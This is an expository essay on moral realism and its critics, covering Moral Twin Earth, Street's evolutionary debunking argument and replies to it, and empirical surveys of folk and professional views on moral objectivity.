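Lewis could not rely on this comparison alone, since he offered his theory as a definition. But he could say that true definitions need not be obvious. English speakers know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" doesn't, but few could state the rule. The philosopher Frank Jackson similarly thinks that people can use moral words competently without recognising the correct analysis of them. If so, a question can feel open even though the definition has already settled it.

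These replies show that Moore did not refute naturalism, but the question about goodness still seems different from the question about water. Once chemists have shown that water is H2O, it makes little sense to keep asking whether H2O is really water. If a philosopher somehow showed that goodness was pleasantness, people who cared more about knowledge than pleasure could still ask why they should pursue what is pleasant. *The Argument from Queerness* describes this as a concern that naturalists leave out the sense in which values are supposed to guide us.

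### Moral Twin Earth

If "good" works like "water", it should refer to whatever natural property causes us to use it as we do. Horgan and Timmons test this by adapting a story of Hilary Putnam's. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. Its people call this liquid "water". When they say "Water is not H2O", they are right and don't contradict us, because their word refers to XYZ.

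*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) supposes that the difference is moral: praise on Earth depends on whether an act maximises happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it depends on whether the act conforms to Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. People there use "right" when deliberating and when praising each other, just as we do.

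| Word | What regulates its use on Earth | What regulates its use on the twin planet | Do the two planets seem to disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | H2O | XYZ | No |
| "Right" | Maximising happiness | Conforming to the categorical imperative | Yes |

In Harman's example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man in Room 306 and distributing his organs. Suppose this would maximise happiness but break the categorical imperative. A visitor from Earth says the operation would be right, and her host says it would not. If "right" works like "water", both are correct and they have no more to argue about than people who use "bank" for different things. But they seem to be disagreeing about whether to kill the man. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* puts the objection, the causal theory gives "good" different referents in two communities where the word plays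 the same role.

A naturalist could say that our reactions to such an outlandish story are unreliable. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk these reactions, and Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. A naturalist could also say that the visitor and her host disagree about what to do, even though both speak truly. But this is how Stevenson explained disagreement between people who merely report their feelings, and naturalists were hoping for a better explanation.

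The story is just as much a problem for subjectivists who tie the reference of "good" to a community's responses, since the responses on the two planets could differ as they did in Ashby and Barrow. Sean Holland extended the argument to theories that compare values with colours and explain both by our responses. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that this extension depends crucially on Holland's choice of target, a theory that explains moral value *directly* by responses. Subjectivists who think that all informed people would respond alike can also deny that the twins are fully informed. Björnsson and Francén Olinder raised much the same problem for non-naturalists.

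### What we cannot help assuming

Non-naturalists can answer Harman by denying that we may believe in facts only if they explain our observations. In *Moral explanation*, Majors (2007) urges non-naturalists to stay open to the possibility that moral properties have effects, but many have looked for a different way to justify belief in moral facts.

Enoch answers the objection that independent values explain nothing in *Taking Morality Seriously*. He argues that we are entitled to believe in electrons, which figure in our best explanations, because we could not reasonably give up trying to explain the world and cannot do it without relying on such beliefs. He thinks that deliberating about what to do is equally impossible to give up. We can pick between two identical tins of soup without deliberating. But suppose Clara is deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near her sick father.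 She is trying to get the decision right, which makes sense only if she assumes that some considerations really count for or against going. If deliberation needs that assumption as much as science needs electrons, Enoch thinks we are justified in making it.

One objection to Enoch's argument is that needing something to be true is no evidence that it is. Enoch can reply that the same goes for explanation, because our wish to understand the world doesn't guarantee that it can be understood. But explanations that involve electrons also lead to predictions that could turn out false, and Clara has no comparable way to test whether her father's illness is a reason to stay.

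Subjectivists also object that Clara may need to assume that there is a better and a worse answer, but not that the answer is independent of her attitudes. She might be trying to find out what she would care about most if she thought clearly. Enoch would say that deliberation doesn't feel like this, since Clara is thinking about her father and the job rather than her own reactions. A subjectivist can accept this, because people choosing a dessert usually think about the cake, even though their tastes settle which dessert is better for them.

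Terence Cuneo replies to Mackie in *The Normative Web* (2007) that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either, meaning facts about what we have reason to believe. The fossil record is a reason to believe in evolution, whatever we would like to be true, and this reason seems just as hard to find in a physicist's description of the world as a reason not to torture. But if there are no reasons for belief, there is no reason to believe Mackie's conclusion. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends moral facts by pointing out that the same objection applies to other facts we don't want to reject.

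Christopher Cowie defends the error theory against this argument in *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* (2019). On his view, judgements about evidence do not involve the kind of authority that makes moral judgements suspect. Fossils make evolution more likely, and this can be true even if no mind-independent standard requires us to believe in evolution. Joyce has also argued that an error theory about moral norms need not extend to epistemic norms. An error theorist could treat the rules of inquiry much as Mackie treated the rules of chess, as requirements that apply to people who take part.

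This makes the error theory consistent. Mackie's followers can offer strong evidence for their view without claiming that everyone is bound to respond to it. But they must also say that a man who sees that all the evidence is against him, and goes on believing what he likes, violates only the rules of an activity he has abandoned. This is hard to accept, because most of us think he is making a mistake whether or not he cares about inquiry. Subjectivists who think that *all* reasons come from attitudes have the same difficulty, since they would have to find something in his attitudes that gives him a reason to follow the evidence.

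Even if Cuneo is right about reasons for belief, that may not be enough for morality. *The Argument from Queerness* notes that the demands of reason might be purely formal, requiring only that our beliefs and desires be consistent. Caligula could meet all of those demands. To show that he has a reason to stop, a realist would have to show that some binding demands concern what to care about.

In *The Moral Universe* (2024), Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau try to say where such demands come from. They defend non-naturalism and trace moral standards to the essences of moral properties, such as what it is for something to be wrong. If it is part of the essence of wrongness that humiliating people for fun is wrong, then such humiliation is wrong in every possible world where it occurs. That would explain why moral features depend on natural ones. It would also answer a question Moore left open,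 by tracing the necessity of this dependence to the nature of value itself.

A critic in the spirit of Horgan and Timmons will ask why there should be a property with that essence. We could define "blasphemous" so that offending God is part of the essence of blasphemy, but this would not show that anything offends God. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau proposed in 2014 that some moral claims, such as the claim that killing people for recreation is wrong, are true in virtue of the concepts involved. Daan Evers and Bart Streumer objected in 2016 that this wrongly implies that error theorists have a defective grasp of moral concepts. An appeal to essences is less open to that objection, since someone can have the concept of water without knowing its essence. But chemists could show doubters that a glass contains H2O, whereas non-naturalists have to rely on our conviction that humiliating people for fun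 is wrong, which is what an error theorist asks them to justify.

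## Evolution and the reliability of value judgements

Realists rely on convictions such as the belief that humiliating people for fun is wrong. Natural selection probably helped to produce many of these convictions. Harman had asked whether moral facts help to explain moral beliefs. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks why people's values should match evaluative truths that don't depend on those values if selection explains much of what people value.

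Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" starts with judgements that people make almost everywhere. They think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures who thought the opposite, and took a child's hunger as a reason to withhold food, would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that some of these tendencies are older than our species.

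Street thinks that selection directly shaped unreflective tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks. She doesn't claim that people inherit moral beliefs, and she thinks people can reject these tendencies when they reflect. But if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too. Darwin speculated that if we had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would feel a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street adds the example of male lions, which kill cubs fathered by other males. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

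### Luck or tracking

Realists have to say whether these evolutionary pressures were related to the independent truths about value. If they were unrelated, Street compares our situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Creatures could value countless different things, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the right ones. Realists would then have to conclude that most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.

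Realists can reply that people correct for evolution's influence by reflecting on their values. Street answers that we can assess an evaluative judgement only by relying on others. If most of the judgements we started with are mistaken, the ones we use to correct the rest are likely to be mistaken too. Some realists deny that selection shaped all of our judgements, and Berker lists Derek Parfit and Peter Singer among them. The belief that a stranger's suffering matters as much as one's own is a plausible exception, since it is hard to see how it would have helped anyone leave more descendants. But Street could say that people reached it by extending an inherited concern about suffering.

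The other possibility is that selection and the truth about value are connected. Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On her rival hypothesis, the adaptive link account, parents who valued their children fed them, and the children survived, whether or not the parents' judgement was true.

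Street thinks the adaptive link account is better for three reasons:

- It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent evaluative truths.
- It is clearer. Animals that fail to notice a fire get burnt, but an irreducible truth about value can't burn or eat anyone, so it is unclear how noticing one would help.
- It explains more. People tend to favour their own group, perhaps because group members were more likely to be relatives or to return favours. The tracking account can't explain this tendency by its truth if outsiders in fact matter just as much.

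Naturalists can more easily explain why recognising value might be useful, because they think evaluative facts are natural facts. Street replies that they still have to work out *which* natural facts these are, and that they do so using judgements that selection has shaped.

Another reply is that our ability to recognise value is a by-product of some other ability, as our ability to do astrophysics presumably is. Street objects that such a specialised ability would be no more likely to arise by accident than an eye. Her objection assumes that recognising value requires a special faculty. If people recognise value with the same general powers of reasoning they use in astrophysics, no specialised ability had to arise by accident.

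### The subjectivist's explanation

Subjectivists can accept the adaptive link account in full. On their view, selection helped to give us our attitudes, and those attitudes make things good or bad. Creatures that minded breaking their bones did better than those that didn't, and on Street's view a broken bone is bad for us because our aversion to it withstands scrutiny in light of our other attitudes. The match between our value judgements and what is valuable is then no more surprising than the fact that most English speakers use the word "dog" correctly, since their usage determines what is correct. Individuals can still make mistakes.

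Berker doubts that this explains enough. On Street's view, each person's attitudes determine that person's reasons, so when I judge what you have reason to do, my judgement has to match something that doesn't depend on me. I could find out about your attitudes by observing you, but to infer your reasons from them I would also have to know that attitudes determine reasons. A realist who knew that pain was bad could likewise find out what was bad for people by observing who was in pain.

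Subjectivists have to explain how they know their theory is true. If they rely on evaluative judgements to support it, Street's argument threatens them too. She replies that an alien with completely different values could accept the same theory for the same reasons. But an alien who was certain enough that Caligula had no reason to torture people would not accept it. Subjectivism gives a simple explanation of why our values aren't hopelessly mistaken, but only to people who already have grounds for believing it.

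### Assuming one value and deriving the match

Berker points out that realists have another option, since selection might have made our judgements match the truth even if their truth was not what made them useful. Suppose a friend tells you that she intends to stay at home tomorrow, you believe her, and she does stay at home. Her intention explains both your belief and her staying, though neither caused the other.

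A similar explanation of evaluative beliefs, which philosophers call a third-factor account, holds that the same natural fact helps to cause a belief and to make it true. Robert Nozick gave an early version in 1981. Helping one's children escape predators protects them, which both helps one's genes to spread and makes the help good.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) thinks the challenge is strongest when it asks realists to explain the correlation between our evaluative beliefs and the independent truths. To explain it, he assumes that survival, or whatever else selection favours, is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures whose evaluative beliefs lead them to do what helps them survive. If survival is good, many of the acts these creatures believe to be good really are good to some extent. He compares this to a pre-established harmony,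 as when two clocks agree because somebody set them both to the right time.

Erik Wielenberg assumes that any creature with certain mental abilities has moral rights. Believing that one has rights requires those same abilities, so anyone who believes that they have rights is correct, whatever evolutionary history led to the belief. This explains why that belief matches the moral truth, but not why many other moral beliefs do.

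In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who has it. Our ancestors who enjoyed nutritious food, sex, company and seeing their children do well pursued these things more eagerly, and so left more descendants. People came to think such things were good partly because they enjoyed them. If pleasure is usually good, those beliefs are usually true. Selection made people enjoy food, which made eating good for them, and also led them to believe that eating was good. It did not have to give them the ability to detect a value that food already had.

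Some evolved tendencies don't seem to depend on pleasure. Skarsaune mentions repaying harm with harm, admiring altruists and giving outsiders less weight. He thinks these have less influence on our beliefs because people can reject them. Christian ethics rejects retaliation, Nietzsche rejects the admiration of altruists, and most people Skarsaune knows reject giving outsiders less weight, but hardly anyone can help thinking it is bad to starve. Duties to one's own children are a harder case for him. Parents may enjoy seeing their children do well, but few think they would owe their children nothing if the enjoyment stopped.

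Skarsaune's argument doesn't require him to show that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they aren't, we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin or that army cooks have reason to make the food tasty, and we are wrong about a great deal else. Realists would then have to accept that many or most of our evaluative beliefs are false, but so should everyone else, so Skarsaune argues that this is not an objection to realism.

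### Whether this begs the question

Street objects that these replies assume the kind of belief that is in doubt. Berker describes how Street compares them to two arguments for trusting eyesight. The first is that there are six chairs in the room and someone has judged that there are six, so that person's evolved eyesight must be reliable. The second is that animals that saw objects accurately were less likely to run into them or be eaten by them, so selection favoured accurate eyesight. The second argument also relies on observation, but it explains why accuracy was useful. Street thinks third-factor accounts are like the first.

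The objection is partly right. Philosophers who had evolved like lions could assume that continuing one's own line is good, note that selection had led them to believe they should kill their rivals' cubs, and conclude that this belief was true. Their argument would be as coherent as Enoch's. A third-factor account therefore gives people who doubt its starting assumption no reason to accept that assumption.

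But Enoch and Skarsaune need only show that realists who already believe survival or pleasure is good can explain why our other evaluative beliefs tend to be true. They succeed to a considerable extent, and the explanation isn't trivial, because it could have failed. If most of our evolved tendencies had been like the tendency to give outsiders less weight, assuming that pain is bad would not have shown that our other beliefs were reliable.

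Street can still ask how realists know that the starting assumption is true. Berker replies that her own account has the same difficulty, because she explains the reliability of our judgements about reasons by assuming that attitudes determine reasons.

### What evidence of error there is

Street's argument can be read as claiming either that we have no good reason to think our evaluative beliefs are right, or that we have good reason to think they are wrong. Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that realists can resist it on either reading.

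On the first reading, a good reason to trust a set of beliefs must not rely on any of those beliefs. We have no such reason to trust our evaluative beliefs, but we have none to trust perception either, because any check on our senses, such as comparing what we see with what we hear, has to use them. If we had to give up every belief we could not support independently, we would also have to give up the theory of evolution.

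On the second reading, Street has to show that selection tended to lead us away from the truth. Vavova gives the example of racism. Being suspicious of people who look different may have helped our ancestors, but discriminating against them is wrong, so the useful belief was false. This is good evidence of error, but it relies on a moral belief. If we may rely on moral beliefs, we can say that pain is bad and survival is good, and that selection therefore led us to some important truths. If we may not, morality could be about anything, and we can't tell whether selection led us away from the truth about it.

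Street could reply that we don't need to know the truth to see that we have probably missed it. Suppose a machine picks a date at random and makes you believe that a certain battle took place then. You can tell that your belief is probably false without knowing the real date, because you know that the battle happened on one of many possible dates. But we probably can't assign odds in the same way to everything that might conceivably be valuable.

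That still leaves Enoch's question of why our beliefs and the independent truths should match. Vavova accepts that this may be a legitimate question but thinks it has little to do with evolution. Street says that her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian", because any good explanation of our values that didn't mention independent truths would raise it. As Berker notes, even a being who had come into existence five minutes ago could ask why its values should be correct.

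### Could our beliefs easily have been false?

Learning where a belief came from can give us reason to abandon it without giving us direct evidence that it is false. In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane asks how an evolutionary explanation could do this to our moral beliefs. The explanation might show that these beliefs are not *safe*, meaning that we could easily have had false beliefs instead. Or it might show that they are not *sensitive*, meaning that we would have held them even if they had been false.

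Our beliefs could easily have been different without being false. For example, a woman looks out of the window and believes that it is raining. It could easily have been dry, but then she would have seen that and believed it was dry.

Realists usually think that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. So if our basic moral beliefs are true, we could easily have had false ones only if we could easily have had different ones. But selection may have made it almost inevitable that creatures like us would value their own survival and their children. If so, and if these beliefs are true, they are safe, meaning that we could not easily have had false ones instead. Clarke-Doane claims only that an evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs gives us no reason to think that we could easily have had different ones. The examples of bees and lions don't give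 us a reason either, because evolution would have had to take a very different course for hundreds of millions of years for us to have evolved like bees.

Critics of realism gain little by arguing that our moral beliefs are not sensitive, meaning that we would still hold them if they were false. On the standard theory of such conditionals, beliefs in necessary truths are automatically sensitive, because there is no possible situation in which they are false. If we imagine an impossible situation in which our moral beliefs are false, we would probably still hold them. But we would also still believe in chairs if, impossibly, atoms arranged in the shape of a chair did not make one, and nobody gives up believing in chairs for that reason.

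Clarke-Doane adds that if the argument undermines moral beliefs, it also undermines beliefs about numbers. Suppose a creature that believes 1 + 1 = 0 sees one lion to its left and another to its right, and walks out into the open. To explain why the lions eat it, we have to mention two different lions, but we don't have to assume that numbers exist.

His defence of realism depends on a principle he calls Modal Security, which says that information can undermine all our beliefs of a certain kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that some versions of this principle are too strong because they don't allow for clear cases of undermining.

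An example suggests why. A company puts a drug in a town's water that makes everyone believe that 317 is prime. It chose that number because its director liked the look of it. The number is prime, and nobody in the town could easily have believed otherwise, so the belief is safe. But a resident who learnt about the drug and had never checked the number should stop being sure. Clarke-Doane could reply that learning about the drug makes her doubt whether the belief is true, and hence whether it is safe. But then her doubt about safety comes from her doubt about truth and doesn't explain it. Our moral beliefs might also be safe in a way that doesn't remove the reason for doubt, and while the resident can check whether 317 is prime by dividing, we can check a moral belief only by relying on other moral beliefs.

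### Pain as the test case

Street argues that pain is not bad independently of our attitudes, even though it looks like the best example of something that is. She asks realists to choose whether a sensation can be a pain if the person having it doesn't unreflectively take it to count in favour of making it stop.

If pain can be enjoyed, a patient with a broken leg might take a drug that made him enjoy it. Street thinks the patient should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but she finds it implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. If a realist insists that it does, Street repeats her original argument that creatures that enjoyed the sensations of injury would have left few descendants, so natural selection explains why we think those sensations are bad, whether or not they are.

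Suppose instead that a sensation can be a pain only if the person having it is against it in this way. Street concludes that the badness of pain then depends on an evaluative attitude after all.

Skarsaune objects that she runs together four states:

- disliking a sensation
- feeling moved to avoid it
- believing that there is reason to stop it
- believing that it is bad

Pain can't require either of these beliefs, because animals that lack the concepts of a reason and of badness can feel pain. It may require dislike of the sensation or a motive to avoid it, but realists never said that the badness of pain was independent of those. Parfit thinks that our dislike of a sensation is part of what makes it painful. Thomas Nagel thinks that pain is objectively bad and that anyone in pain unreflectively wants to be rid of it. Skarsaune objects that if Street's definition of realism excludes views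 like these, it excludes the realists she is arguing against. He knows of no realist theory that her argument about pain would affect.

His complaint is fair, since a realist can say that the sensation and the dislike are bad together. Street herself allows something similar when she says that Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, but that realists think no *further* attitude was needed to make him depraved. However, Skarsaune's own definition of realism is too weak to separate it from subjectivism. He requires only that evaluative facts be independent of beliefs and judgements, and a theory that derives all value from desires could meet that condition.

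Even if we accept a better definition, Street can ask how we know that disliked sensations are bad, since selection would have led us to think so whether or not it was true. A realist may answer that a person in agony doesn't need a theory to know that the agony is bad. But Street could reply that a strong evolved aversion would feel just like such knowledge.

### Belief in values and their existence

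Even if Street's argument works, it might show only that we know little about independent values, not that there are none. Shafer-Landau, in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, observes that this kind of criticism is compatible with the truth of our moral judgements. Clarke-Doane gives the example of a man who tells you about a new species of bird and turns out to be a pathological liar. You should stop believing what he told you, but you wouldn't conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think.

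Street's argument against realism assumes that we know a good deal about value. Given this assumption, if evolutionary theory is true, and it and realism together imply that we know almost nothing about value, then realism must be false. Berker points out that she calls scepticism about value implausible but doesn't argue that it is false. At most, her argument shows that either realism is false or we are largely ignorant of what is good. Someone who is certain that torture is wrong will prefer to give up realism, but someone who is equally certain that torture would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it will conclude that one of Street's premises is false.

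Philosophers still disagree about whether we can know mind-independent truths about value. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson holds that evaluative language often expresses such truths and that we know many of them. He also replies to Street's criticism of naturalist realists such as Sturgeon. In his 2026 comments on the book, Clarke-Doane argues that even this knowledge wouldn't settle what *to* do. His objection doesn't depend on how we came to have our values, so realists would still have to address it even if they fully answered Street.

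## Whether ordinary thought assumes objective values

Realists spend much of their time answering objections such as Mackie's, Harman's and Street's, and many of them think this is all they need to do, because people are realists until somebody gives them a good reason not to be. Joyce quotes three of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. David Brink wrote in 1989 that "Moral Realism should be our metaethical starting point", and that we should give it up only if it commits us to something unacceptable about what exists or what we can know. David McNaughton thought that realists only have to rebut the arguments against them. Jonathan Dancy argued that because we experience actions and people as having moral properties, we should assume that they do unless something counts against it.

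This burden-of-proof argument matters because many disputes about realism end without a clear winner. If realism is the default view, it prevails whenever neither side has the better argument. Even Mackie and Blackburn accepted that they started at a disadvantage.

Joyce asks whether ordinary people really are realists, and whether it would matter if they were. He suspects that the distinction between realism and its rivals is too fine for most people to have a view on. Some ordinary habits also seem to count against realism. We take a doctor's word about medicine, but few of us would change our minds about eating meat because an expert told us it was wrong. A realist can reply that we would be reluctant even if there were moral facts, because we don't know who the moral experts are.

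On the second question, Joyce points out that many people expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, but nobody counts this expectation against Newtonian physics, which predicts that the ball will go straight. The comparison is slightly unfair to realists, because anyone can test that prediction with a ball and a tube, whereas no similar test could show that values depend on attitudes. But Joyce adds that if anti-realists can explain why people would think of morality as objective even if it weren't, the fact that it seems objective no longer counts against anti-realism. Street and Mackie both offered such explanations.

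### Can both sides be right?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and tastes. Examples were that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, and that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then picked five statements about which the student had a strong view, two of them ethical, and said that somebody else had disagreed. They asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was.

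Students scored 3 for a statement if they had called it true or false and thought the other person was mistaken. They scored 1 if they had called it an opinion and thought neither person had to be mistaken, and 2 if they mixed these answers. In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer, instead of choosing between true, false and opinion.

| Average score, from 1 to 3 | Facts | Ethics | Conventions | Tastes |
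|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.91 | 2.56 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Second experiment | 2.70 | 2.60 | 1.97 | 1.43 |

These averages, which make ethics look almost as objective as fact, cover only statements the students felt strongly about. Their answers varied much more across the full list. In the first experiment, 68 per cent said it was true that opening fire on a crowd was wrong. Only 36 per cent said it was true that giving anonymously to charity was good, although nearly everyone agreed with the statement. Only 2 per cent said it was true that abortion was permissible in the case described.

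The word "true" was also a poor test of realism. In the same experiment, 86 per cent of the students called a statement about driving on the left true, and 80 per cent did so for one about red lights. Traffic rules depend on human decisions, so people can call a statement true without thinking that it is stance-independent.

Later experiments found more variation. Hopster (2019) reviews them in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* and finds that people consistently treat some moral questions as more objective than others. The less agreement people think there is about an issue, the less objective they take it to be. People gradually become more objectivist with age, except in their early twenties, when they become more relativist. When two people from the same group disagree, participants usually say that one must be mistaken, but they are readier to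 say that both can be right if the two come from very different cultures. Pölzler argues that even the early studies, properly interpreted, show this mixture of views. Sarkissian, in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, calls ordinary people's commitments "woolier than most philosophers have assumed".

Some of the variation may come from how experimenters describe the disagreement. In *Folk moral objectivism*, a study of harmful actions, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) varied whether an alien who disagreed with people could understand the action. With this and other design changes, they found high rates of objectivism. This makes sense, because an alien who doesn't know what pain is may not really be disagreeing with us about whether it is wrong to cause it.

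### Giving people the full list of views

If two neighbours disagree about whether an act is wrong, a realist will say that one of them is mistaken. Someone who thinks the majority in each culture determines what is wrong there will say the same, because the neighbours share a culture. Many early experiments counted both respondents as realists.

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to separate moral claims from claims about the nature of morality. They explained the difference to 98 people recruited online and 74 students at the College of Charleston, then tested whether participants had understood it. After excluding 55 people, mostly for careless or confused answers, they analysed the remaining 117.

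One question closely resembled Enoch's test about smoking and top hats. The main realist option was that a wrong act would still be wrong even if you, or most people in your culture, thought it wasn't. The table paraphrases all six options.

| What participants could choose | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks | 20% |
| Acts are wrong only if God forbids them | 12% |
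| Acts are wrong only if most people in the culture think so | 27% |
| Acts are wrong only if the individual thinks so | 7% |
| Moral claims aim to state facts, but there are no such facts | 4% |
| Moral claims only express feelings or attitudes | 30% |

Across four general questions like this one, 77 per cent of answers were anti-realist. Participants also considered disagreements about particular statements, such as whether men who violently punish their children are cruel, and about 89 per cent of those answers were anti-realist. Half the participants consistently gave anti-realist answers, and none consistently gave realist ones. Pölzler and Wright counted the answers about God as realist. If God's attitudes count as attitudes, as they do on Milo's definition, the realist share falls to 13 per cent on the general questions and 8 per cent on the particular ones.

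When Pölzler and Wright ignored their follow-up questions about people from different cultures, as earlier researchers had in effect done, the realist share rose to 35 per cent on the general disagreement question and 40 per cent on the particular ones. This suggests that these earlier researchers had counted many cultural relativists as realists.

One weakness of the study is that most questions had four anti-realist options and only two realist ones, so random answers would favour anti-realism. Pölzler and Wright reply that when they used the same kind of disagreement question about scientific statements in a separate study, most people gave realist answers. A more serious problem is that participants' answers depended heavily on the question. Only 7 per cent chose individual subjectivism when they read a description of it, but 47 per cent gave the individual subjectivist's answer about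 two people who disagreed, so many participants can't have had a settled view. The study also had no option that mentioned idealised attitudes, so it doesn't show whether anybody thinks about value as Lewis or Firth did.

Brink's claim about common sense was that moral thought and practice presuppose realism, whether or not people would say so if asked. He had already said that it was not a prediction about "a Gallup poll on the issue of moral realism". The distinction is reasonable, since people follow many rules of grammar they couldn't state. But realists then need evidence of what people presuppose, and Pölzler and Wright complain that realists have so far offered little except a few contested thought experiments. They add that disagreement is part of everyday life, so asking people about it may reveal assumptions they have never put into words.

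### What participants thought the questions meant

Goodwin and Darley asked their participants to explain why the other person disagreed with them, and excluded only 7 of 102 answers because the participant had misunderstood the disagreement. Bush and Moss (2020) reexamined 100 of these explanations in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*. By their count, only 41 per cent clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, while 44 per cent attributed it to something else and 15 per cent were unclear. One participant suggested that someone who didn't condemn a bank robbery must be imagining extreme circumstances. A realist could then say that neither person is mistaken, because they are judging different robberies.

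People also say that both sides can be right when they merely don't know which side is. James Beebe asked about a disagreement over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. In the United States, 45 per cent of participants said that both people could be correct, and he and his colleagues found similar figures in China (53 per cent), Poland (48 per cent) and Ecuador (53 per cent). These participants probably meant that either person might be correct, not that the truth about what Caesar drank is relative. If people answer moral questions in the same way, their greater uncertainty about abortion would explain why it seems less objective to them than robbery.

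Asking people directly whether moral truth is objective doesn't solve the problem. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults what it would mean for moral truth to be objective. Bush counted three answers as describing mind-independence, and Moss counted none. Twenty-three people gave something close to the opposite meaning, such as that everyone has different views about what is moral. Bush and Moss judged the answers strictly, and the results bore on their own thesis. They doubted, for instance, that "it's a fact, not an opinion" described mind-independence, since a relativist can also believe in moral facts. But even before they compared notes, Bush had accepted only seven answers.

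Pölzler and Wright's participants had more help, and 97 per cent of them correctly answered a question about the difference between moral claims and claims about morality. But fewer could apply the distinction at the first attempt, when 35 per cent of the students and 69 per cent of the online participants sorted all 14 example sentences correctly. Bush and Moss also object that researchers who train people in philosophy learn only what those people would think if they began to study it, not what they ordinarily think. Researchers therefore seem to have to choose between participants who misunderstand the question and participants whose answers may have been influenced by the explanation.

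People's answers to the disagreement question may not show whether they are realists, even if they understand it perfectly. It asks whether two conflicting judgements can both be correct, which is a test of relativism. A follower of Firth would say that only one person can be right, because every ideal observer sets the same standard, but would still think that the standard comes from attitudes. Hopster similarly points out that subjectivists are as willing as realists to call moral claims true or false. A better question would ask whether an act would still be wrong if everyone's attitudes to it changed but the act and its effects stayed the same. When Hopster wrote, nobody had tested which claims of this kind people accept. Pölzler and Wright's realist option came close, but it mentioned only what people *think* is wrong, and subjectivists usually appeal to what people want or approve of.

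People may also be answering a question about tolerance. Hopster describes a hypothesis from Jennifer Wright and her colleagues that people call a moral issue objective when they are unwilling to tolerate other views about it, and subjective when they are willing to discuss it. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge objectivists and relativists socially, and connected these judgements with signals of tolerance and intolerance. If people say "both of them can be right" partly to show respect for those who disagree, the answer is weak evidence of what they think makes an act wrong.

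### What philosophers say

Philosophers should understand the terms "moral realism" and "moral anti-realism", and in 2009 the PhilPapers Survey asked 931 of them, from 99 departments, to choose between the two. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report in *What do philosophers believe?* that 56.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism. In 2020 the survey put the same question to a larger and more international group. Of the 1,719 who answered, 62 per cent favoured realism and 26 per cent anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

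We can't conclude that realism became more popular, because the two surveys covered different populations and treated skipped questions differently. When the organisers compared similar departments across the two surveys, realism was not among the positions whose support changed most.

The survey did not define "moral realism". A philosopher who used the word as Sayre-McCord does could have chosen realism while believing that attitudes make moral claims true. Another question in 2020, which 1,024 philosophers answered, offered more specific theories:

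| Theory | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Some philosophers chose more than one theory, so between 52 and 58 per cent accepted naturalist realism, non-naturalism or both, compared with the 62 per cent who accepted "moral realism". Fewer people answered the second question, which may account for some of the gap, but some constructivists may also call themselves realists. Constructivists like Street are subjectivists in the sense used here. Some who call themselves naturalist realists, such as Railton, may be too.

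Philosophers are also much less inclined to think that beauty is objective than that morality is. In a 2020 survey, 44 per cent of philosophers chose the view that aesthetic value is objective, and 41 per cent the view that it is subjective. So even if philosophers' opinions create a presumption in favour of moral realism, that presumption doesn't extend to value in general.

### What would follow if people were realists

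If better experiments showed that most people assume stance-independent values, that would be evidence about what moral words mean. Hopster argues that what a concept involves must match fairly closely what its users take it to involve, since otherwise philosophers who analyse it are changing the subject. The finding would therefore support Mackie's claim that ordinary moral thought is committed to objectivity. It would also count against subjectivists who say they are describing ordinary thought, but not against those who, like Lewis and Railton, are willing to revise it. The evidence still wouldn't be conclusive, because "wrong" may work like "water", which people can use correctly without knowing what it refers to.

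The finding might also create a presumption that such values exist, but only if people are in a position to know. Hopster observes that physicists give almost no weight to untrained intuitions about particles. Realists can answer that people have everyday experience of right and wrong but not of particles. But they would need to show that this is experience of something independent of our attitudes, which subjectivists deny.

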